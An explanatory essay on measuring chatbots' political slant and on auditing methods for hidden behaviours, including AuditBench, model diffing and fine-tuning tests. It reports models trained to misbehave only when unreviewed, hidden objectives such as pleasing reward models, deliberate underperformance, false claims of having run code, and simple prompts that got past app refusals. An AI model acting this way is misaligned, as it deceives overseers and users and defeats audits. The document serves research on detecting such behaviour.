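In October 2026 Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races for Congress and governor. The studio told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the two models picked the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

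Convovo used the APIs, but the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. OpenAI replied that the API result doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh answered that simple prompts could get around the refusals, and that the apps' recommendations then largely matched his earlier results.

OpenAI is right about ordinary use. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the vote. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

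But an app that won't name a candidate can still slant its answers. Participants in that audit asked ChatGPT each question with its memory of earlier chats on and with it off. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. These preliminary results complicate the idea that ChatGPT has a single leaning, because the same model's answers moved slightly left for Democrats and slightly right for Republicans.

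### Leaning, willingness and sources

At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh repeated 30 of the races with web search turned off, giving the models the candidates' names.

| Model | Democrat | Republican | Declined | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 24 | 1 | 5 | −0.77 |
| Grok | 3 | 0 | 27 | −0.10 |

The averages combine two quantities. Let $r$ be the share of answers that take a side, and $q$ the share of those that go to the right. Scoring a refusal as 0 gives

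$$L=r\,(2q-1).$$

GPT took a side in 25 of 30 races, so $r$ is 0.83, and $q$ is 0.04. Grok refused so often that its $r$ was only 0.1, which would keep its average near zero whatever its preference. An examiner could mistake such a model for a balanced one. An examiner could also make the opposite error, because training that makes a model more willing to answer will increase the size of $L$ even if $q$ stays the same.

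Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is "in the weights", while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. The evidence for GPT is fairly good, because it still chose Democrats when it had nothing to read. The evidence for Grok is weaker. Three picks are too few to show a preference, since a model choosing at random would pick the same party all three times in a quarter of cases. Search results may have slanted Grok's choices, but they may also have given it enough information to make a choice, and so revealed a preference it already had.

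A model's search results also depend on its search terms. Grok searched more for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and ChatGPT more for healthcare and abortion. ChatGPT also searched more for the Democrat and sometimes overlooked the Republican, which can slant an answer even if every page it reads is fair. These search terms come from either the model's weights or its instructions. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions that the researchers couldn't see, so nobody outside the company can tell which produced Grok's search terms.

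In Convovo's test, Grok cited X in 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also cited nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced the sources five models used for the Senate races and describe Grok as favoring the New York Times. Both accounts may be accurate, because a model asked to recommend a candidate may search for voter guides, while one asked to explain a race may search for news.

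Swapping sources between models would help to separate the effect of the sources from a model's own leaning. An examiner could save the pages that Grok and GPT each found for a race, then give each model the other's pages. If Grok then chose Democrats, most of its slant would come from the pages it had found. If it still chose Republicans, the slant would come from its weights or its instructions.

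### The developers' low figures

OpenAI's estimate that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show political bias describes something different from the 80% and 97% figures, so the large gap between them is not necessarily a contradiction.

| Source | Setting | What counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schaul | GPT-5.5 by API, 30 words | An answer with only left-leaning positions | 80% |
| Convovo | GPT-6.1 Sol by API, ordered to choose | A Democratic pick | 97% |
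| Algorithms+Elections Project | ChatGPT in users' own accounts | An outright recommendation on how to vote | 2 of 576 |
| OpenAI | A sample of all ChatGPT traffic in 2025 | A response with signs of political bias | under 0.01% |

The first two figures are rates among answers to political questions, in conditions that make a slant easy to see, while OpenAI's is a share of all traffic. The four rows also cover different versions of the model. They can all be correct, but none shows how often ChatGPT favours one side in its normal answers to political questions, which is probably what a voter would want to know.

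Anthropic's high scores for even-handedness don't give that figure either, since a model can pass the paired-prompt test and still take a side when asked directly. A model could also look perfectly consistent by refusing both requests in every pair, so a paired test needs the refusal rate beside the main score. eWeek's *Anthropic*, an article about the test, puts refusal rates at 3% to 5% for the Claude models, 9% for Llama 4 and close to zero for Grok 4.

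### When tests agree and when they don't

Rozado's answer to the weaknesses of single tests was to combine several. Besides the vocabulary comparison and the questionnaires, he had another model judge the politics of policy recommendations and the warmth of comments about 290 public figures. He put the four results for each model on a common scale and averaged them:

$$B_m=\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{x_{mk}-\bar x_k}{s_k},$$

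where $x_{mk}$ is model $m$'s result on measure $k$, and $\bar x_k$ and $s_k$ are the average and standard deviation of that measure over the models.

All four measures put the chat models, on average, left of centre. The multiple-choice format is unlikely to have caused this result, because three of the measures didn't use it. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the four measures were independent. The vocabulary comparison and the policy ratings used the same recommendations, and GPT-4o mini was the judge for two of the measures, so any slant in its judgments would affect both.

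Base models scored near the centre on questionnaires, as in Rozado's 2024 study, but showed a mild leftward slant on the other three measures. Rozado again suspects that the models answered the questionnaires incoherently, so a score near the centre can mean that the test has failed.

The combined index is useful for ranking models but not for finding a neutral one. A model with $B_m=0$ is average for the group, and in January 2025 the average chat model leaned left. Rozado also says that a different mix of measures might give a different ranking.

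Vetto, a newer benchmark, tests neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, in which another model plays the user and four models judge the result. Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 30%. But in the Post's test, Gemini was the model most likely to present both sides. It may be good at summarising both sides in one short answer and bad at staying neutral against a persistent user. Or the judges may share a slant, which Vetto acknowledges as a risk. Either way, the two tests would lead someone looking for a neutral chatbot to opposite conclusions about Gemini.

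If a model leaned the same way in questionnaires, open answers, forced choices and votes on real motions, across many wordings, the best explanation would be a general tendency that is likely to appear in new settings too. Most chat models come fairly close to this consistency, leaning left to varying degrees. Consistent results wouldn't show which stage of training caused the leaning, or how the model behaves in situations unlike any of the tests, including those where it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. When tests disagree, the model may still have a leaning, but a developer should be wary of summarising it with a single number.

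### Opposite slants that cancel

Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged −0.07 in the Post's test. Gemini reached that average by presenting both sides almost every time, whereas Grok took one side in 73% of its answers, sometimes the left's and sometimes the right's. The Decoder notes that Grok gave only the right-leaning position on trans rights, which is also Musk's position.

The spread of the scores separates the two models. For $K$ questions with scores $s_k$ and average $L$, it is

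$$\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k-L)^2},$$

which comes to 0.85 for Grok and 0.25 for Gemini.

A large spread could also come from a model that changes sides at random. The Post's repeated runs don't rule this out, because the overall shares can stay the same while individual answers flip. An examiner would need several answers on each topic to see whether the model stays on the same side. The New York Times found in 2025 that xAI's instructions had moved Grok right on the economy while its answers on abortion stayed left, which is some reason to think Grok does stay on the same side within a topic.

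A developer who looked only at Grok's average would find almost nothing to correct. Correcting the individual answers would mean moving them left on some topics and right on others, but in the experiments with GPT-4.1, training on one topic moved answers on the others in the same direction.

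## Can testing rule out a hidden bias?

Looking at answers topic by topic can reveal opposite slants that cancel out in an average, but only on the topics in the test. A model could favour one side in a setting that no examiner thought to include, such as policy memos about one country, and deny the preference when asked. Testing can put an upper limit on how often such a hidden bias appears in a given kind of question, but it can't show that the bias doesn't exist.

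### What a clean result means

Suppose a model gives slanted answers to a fraction $p$ of questions of some kind. The chance that $n$ independent questions of that kind produce no slanted answer is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac3n .$$

If all 3,000 of a model's test answers are fair, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of slanted answers is about 0.1%. Each day, a model that answers a million such questions could still give nearly 1,000 slanted answers.

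The limit applies only to the kind of question in the sample. Three thousand fair answers about American taxes put no limit on how often the model gives slanted answers about Taiwan. Rewording a question also adds less evidence than asking a new one, so 300 questions in ten wordings each are weaker evidence than 3,000 separate questions.

If a bias appears only in a context that comes up once in 10,000 prompts, the chance that 3,000 prompts miss the context is $0.9999^{3000}$, or about 74%.

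| How often the context comes up | Chance that 3,000 prompts miss it | Chance that 30,000 prompts miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 1,000 prompts | 5% | almost 0 |
| Once in 10,000 | 74% | 5% |
| Once in 100,000 | 97% | 74% |

An examiner who suspects the right context needs only a few prompts to test for a bias there. Guessing the right context is difficult because there are so many possibilities. Just 100 topics, 20 kinds of user, 10 languages and 10 kinds of task make 200,000 combinations.

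Some biases never produce an answer that looks slanted by itself. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two equally good proposals and picks the left-wing one 52% of the time. With 100 choices, the standard error is 5 percentage points, too large to reveal a 2-point slant. With 2,500 choices, the standard error is 1 point, and the slant is just about detectable.

If the grader misses half of all slanted answers, 3,000 clean results put the upper limit on the rate of slanted answers at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If it wrongly flags one fair answer in 200, a test of that size will produce about 15 false alarms that someone has to read.

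An examiner can establish that a model has a bias by finding one setting where the slant appears reliably, ideally with a mirror-image question to show that the model treats the other side differently. Ruling out bias would require testing every setting, including every language and every document a user might paste in.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Suppose instead that it recognises a share $r$ of the test prompts as tests and always answers those fairly. Only the other prompts provide any information, so the limit becomes

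$$p\approx\frac{3}{n(1-r)} .$$

With 3,000 clean answers, the limit rises from 0.1% to 1% if the model recognises 90% of the prompts as tests, and to 10% if it recognises 99%. The examiner doesn't usually know this share, $r$, so running more prompts of the same kind won't solve the problem.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built small models that behave in roughly this way. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One copy left out obvious risks in a user's plan, for instance, and another endorsed faulty reasoning. For each copy, they trained a control to always behave well. They tried ten techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, and collected 100 answers from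 each model with each technique. The misbehaving copies and their controls showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates.

This shows that a model's behaviour can depend on whether there are signs that it is being watched, and that common tests can miss the difference. But these models were explicitly trained on that distinction, and it was stated in the prompt. A commercial model would have to infer from the style of the questions that it was being tested. Audit designers take this possibility seriously, and the 2026 version of Petri, an automated auditing tool, includes improved measures against it.

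None of this is evidence that commercial models hide political opinions from examiners. A political slant could also depend on the setting because of ordinary training. Developers train models to answer political questions even-handedly, but this may work only for questions that resemble the training examples, and not for requests such as a short story or a business plan.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

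Measuring how well examiners find hidden behaviours requires models whose behaviours are already known. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore implanted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, making four models per behaviour, or 56 in total. Two of the behaviours are political. One is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and the other is scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws. Asking the models directly generally doesn't reveal the behaviour.

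The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could hold ordinary conversations with the model it was investigating and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them described the implanted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
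| --- | --- |
| None, only conversation | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that a helper model has started | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's activations. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than conversation, so the helper accounts for much of the tools' success. The investigator often didn't use the techniques well on its own, and in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, it never tried that technique.

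The investigator's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and were also less likely to confess. In that group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

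Tools can make a hidden bias much easier to find. On one of the easier models with scepticism about regulation, the investigator found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs using conversation. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to components related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with a model trained to describe activations in words, and in 15 with either of two tools that don't use activations. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while developing the tools, so the tools may help less on models they hadn't used.

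Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Talking to the model rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that use activations helped. But when the investigator made the model write messages in the user's role, the model invented users from Anthropic. The investigator then followed this clue by comparing how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version. A similar tool might reveal a political slant that appears only for certain users, provided the model's training data mentioned those users.

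Tools can also mislead. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted its effort on them.

To see what an unsuccessful search is worth, let $\pi$ be the examiner's initial probability that a model has a hidden bias, and $d$ the chance that a search would find it. If the search never raises false alarms, finding nothing changes the probability to

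$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)} .$$

If the probability of a hidden bias is 20% before testing, a failed search that had a 58% chance of finding such a bias lowers it to about 10%. A failed search that had a 22.2% chance lowers it to about 16%. Further failed searches would lower it more, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

Real audits are harder than AuditBench because the examiner has no answer key and would have to work out which of the investigator's ten guesses was right. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour and the investigator always makes ten guesses, so the success rates also don't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. However, the investigator was a small model from 2025 with a limited budget, and a newer one may search better.

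### Games with human investigators

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to please reward models. The model learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they give higher ratings to recipes containing chocolate, and it acted on them. The researchers then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

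This is encouraging, but the teams knew they were looking for something. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) adds that even tens of hours of work by researchers didn't guarantee success. It also describes a later game, by Taylor and colleagues, with two models that deliberately did badly on certain tasks and three normal ones. Investigators trying to tell them apart correctly classified only one of the five.

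That game was closer to what a regulator or buyer needs, because it tested whether investigators could identify normal models as well as ones that deliberately performed poorly. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and deliberately poor performance is a different problem from political slant. Still, investigators can't certify that a model is neutral if they can't tell normal models from abnormal ones.

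### How quickly a model learns a behaviour

Kane and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require guessing the context in which a bias appears. They fine-tune the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, with no trace of the hidden context, and let training change only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some context should need only a small change to show it more widely, so it should learn faster than a model that learns the behaviour from scratch.

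To compare models that differ in how fully they can learn the behaviour at all, they calculate

$$R=\frac{\text{behaviour score after training a share of the weights}}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}} .$$

If training every weight raises the score to 50 and training 5% of them raises it to 32, then $R$ is 0.64. The share of weights trained matters a great deal, because no model learns the behaviour when the share is too small, and even models without the hidden behaviour learn it when training can change every weight.

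When training changed 5% of the weights, each of the five models that misbehaved only when nobody was reviewing their answers learned its own hidden behaviour faster than its control did. The researchers then trained each model, without controls, on examples of all five behaviours. Four of the five models nearly reached the full-training score on their own behaviour but not on the others. The exception was the model that left long tasks unfinished.

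They also tested seven of the AuditBench behaviours in versions built on Qwen3-14B. The training examples were related to each hidden behaviour but didn't match it. For the model that was sceptical about AI legislation, they used answers that dismissed internal safety checks and argued for releasing powerful AI quickly. All seven models learned faster than the original Qwen3-14B, and the difference was clearest when training changed 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights. This result makes the test look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had selected models that already showed their behaviour clearly compared with Qwen3-14B. The model that favoured Russia wasn't among the seven.

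The most useful results concern behaviours that nobody had implanted. In long conversations, Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses what looks like emotional distress. It learned to do so openly when training changed 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights, while models from two other developers didn't reach the level they reached with full training. Another group's large automated search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When training changed 5% of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours.

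An examiner has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and needs separate examples for each one. A positive result doesn't show where the behaviour appears. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

A hidden political slant would be harder to test for, because models also learn faster toward opinions they hold openly. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training moved models most where they already leaned the preferred way. If a model learned pro-Russian answers quickly, an examiner would need to compare it with a model that had a similar open leaning on foreign policy but no suspected secret preference. Otherwise, the speed might reflect only the open leaning, which an ordinary questionnaire would have shown.

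### Comparing a model before and after tuning

An examiner who has an earlier version of a model can look for what changed instead of guessing what might be wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average change in a middle layer's activations:

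$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a^{\text{after}}_{i,j}-a^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\big),$$

where $i$ runs over the $N$ texts and $j$ is the token's position. They then translated this change into related words and also used it to steer the tuned model. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary" and began writing recipes, although the web texts had nothing to do with cakes.

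They gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. It identified the broad aim for 30 of 33 models (91%). Without the results, it succeeded for 39%, even when it could send 50 prompts to both versions of the model.

These models had all learned from narrow data. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, and mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the signal. When half the data was unrelated, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5.

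Kocher and colleagues get better results with mixed data from a simpler comparison. A model gives every possible next token a raw score before turning the scores into probabilities. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, they calculate

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{after}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{before}}(x),$$

where $\ell^v$ is the raw score. They repeat this over many ordinary texts and count which tokens tuning raised most often. This requires the raw scores of both versions, but not their weights or activations.

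In a reproduction of Marks and colleagues' model, the resulting list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 implanted biases, including "chocolate". Someone who already knows the biases can easily match that word to the right one, but an investigator who doesn't would learn only that the tuning had something to do with chocolate. In a political case, a word such as "sanctions" might suggest a subject to test without showing which side the model favoured. The list also depends on the choice of texts. Names of colours, which relate to a bias in Spanish answers, appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

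Outsiders can usually examine only a model's answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to two versions of a model and had another language model describe how the answers differed. They then checked the descriptions on 500 new prompts. They found undocumented changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For instance, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

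The method failed to detect that one Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. None of the model's answers to the 1,000 prompts expressed this assumption. Few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to, and the model expresses the assumption only rarely and inconsistently even when a prompt does. The comparison found only that the tuned model's answers were shorter and worse. The method could miss a hidden political assumption in the same way.

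Some apparent differences between models come from the method of comparison. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an artificial example in which a tool seemed to show that two models' components were distributed differently. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed the size of the tool and the number of properties. Barez and colleagues describe a precaution for autoencoders. Researchers adapt the autoencoder separately to the new data and to the new model, and attribute a component to fine-tuning only if it appears when they combine the two.

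### Are implanted biases easier to find?

Almost all the success rates above come from tests on biases that researchers implanted, because they need to know which biases are present to calculate how often a search finds them. But implanted biases may not resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training.

There is good evidence that implanted biases are easier to find inside a model than biases that develop during broader training. Minder and colleagues found strong traces of narrow training inside models but little or no trace of chat training, which is where most models' political habits develop or change. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to examine than ones whose behaviour emerged more diffusely.

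The advantage of behavioural tests is less clear with implanted biases. The models in AuditBench tend not to disclose their biases when asked, while an ordinary leaning may not be hidden. Questionnaires and open questions have shown for years that most chat models lean left, though they give different estimates of how far. An average slant across hundreds of questions is also easier to measure than a preference that appears only in memos about one country. But an implanted behaviour is usually distinct enough to recognise, while a natural slant may consist of slightly warmer adjectives for one party across thousands of answers.

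Some hidden behaviours arise naturally, such as Gemma's apparent distress and Qwen's false claims about running code. Another possible example is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users too much. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that comparing versions of the model could have caught the problem before release. This suggestion is plausible but hypothetical.

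Comparing versions can also miss a political leaning that comes from pre-training, because the leaning is present both before and after tuning and subtracting one version from the other removes it. Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its tuned versions. A before-and-after comparison of OLMo could therefore find no difference, which would correctly indicate that tuning hadn't created the leaning but wouldn't show that the model had none. Comparing models from different developers might help, and Jiralerspong and Bricken (2025) used this approach to look for hidden ideological alignment in Llama and Qwen. But two models trained on similar web text may share a slant, which this comparison could also miss.

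So the success rates probably overstate how well the internal methods would find a political bias that arose naturally. They could overstate or understate how well tests of answers would find one.

### What outside examiners can get

The methods need different kinds of access.

| Access | What an examiner can do | What this can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | Sample questions, search for contexts, compare versions | That a slant exists, or a limit on its rate in similar questions |
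| Ability to fine-tune a chosen share of the weights | Measure how quickly the model learns a suspected behaviour | Evidence of a tendency whose context is unknown |
| Token scores before and after tuning | Find words that tuning made more likely | Subjects to investigate |
| Weights of both versions | Compare activations and steer | Strong clues about narrow training, weak ones about broad training |
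| Training data and system prompts | Read them and repeat the training on a small scale | What the developer taught the model, and some evidence of intent |

Outsiders can do everything in this table only with models whose developers publish the weights, the data and the intermediate versions. With most commercial models, they can only read the model's answers to their prompts and sometimes use a limited fine-tuning service.

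A large buyer can demand more, and the United States government began to do so after a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out how agencies must apply the order when they buy language models. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. New contracts must require truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In a May 2026 letter, the Department of Energy (2026) said agencies must enforce both principles.

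Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable-use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. The summary documents often include test scores, but the minimum list doesn't require the results of a political test. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for:

- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests
- system prompts that guide the model on disputed subjects
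- details of training that affected factual accuracy
- changes made by a reseller

Agencies should avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights where feasible. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply its guidance to those systems too. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The General Services Administration, which runs contracts that many agencies use, has added its own clause. The March 2026 draft would have let the government run automated assessments and suspend a model that failed to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government*. The final version takes effect on 19 October 2026 and covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rulemaking will follow. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’*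 that contractors must provide documentation and testing methods on request, and that the government reserves the right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content".

These rules give agencies enough access to catch a vendor whose model has an obvious slant, and to repeat the vendor's tests with new questions. System prompts are especially useful. The New York Times could show how xAI's instructions had changed Grok's answers only because xAI had published them. But without weights or earlier versions, agencies can't use most of the internal methods, and a vendor's own tests cover only the subjects the vendor chose.

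The ban on intentional bias is also hard to enforce by testing, because a model's answers can show that it is slanted but not that anyone meant it to be. The slant could come from an instruction, from the raters' preferences, or from a training set with more left-leaning than right-leaning text. To tell whether it was deliberate, an agency would need records of how the developer chose the data and ratings. The memo lets agencies ask about some of this, but the information a vendor volunteers may not be enough.

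Unlike outside examiners, an agency can check the answers its own staff get from the model. Suppose staff send 50,000 requests a month and the agency draws 3,000 answers at random. If a careful grader finds no slanted ones, the rate is probably below 0.1%, or at most about 50 answers that month. Because the requests are real, the model can't recognise them as a test, and the estimate applies to the agency's own work. The check doesn't rule out a small average slant that no single answer reveals, and the agency would have to draw a new sample whenever the vendor changed the model or its instructions.
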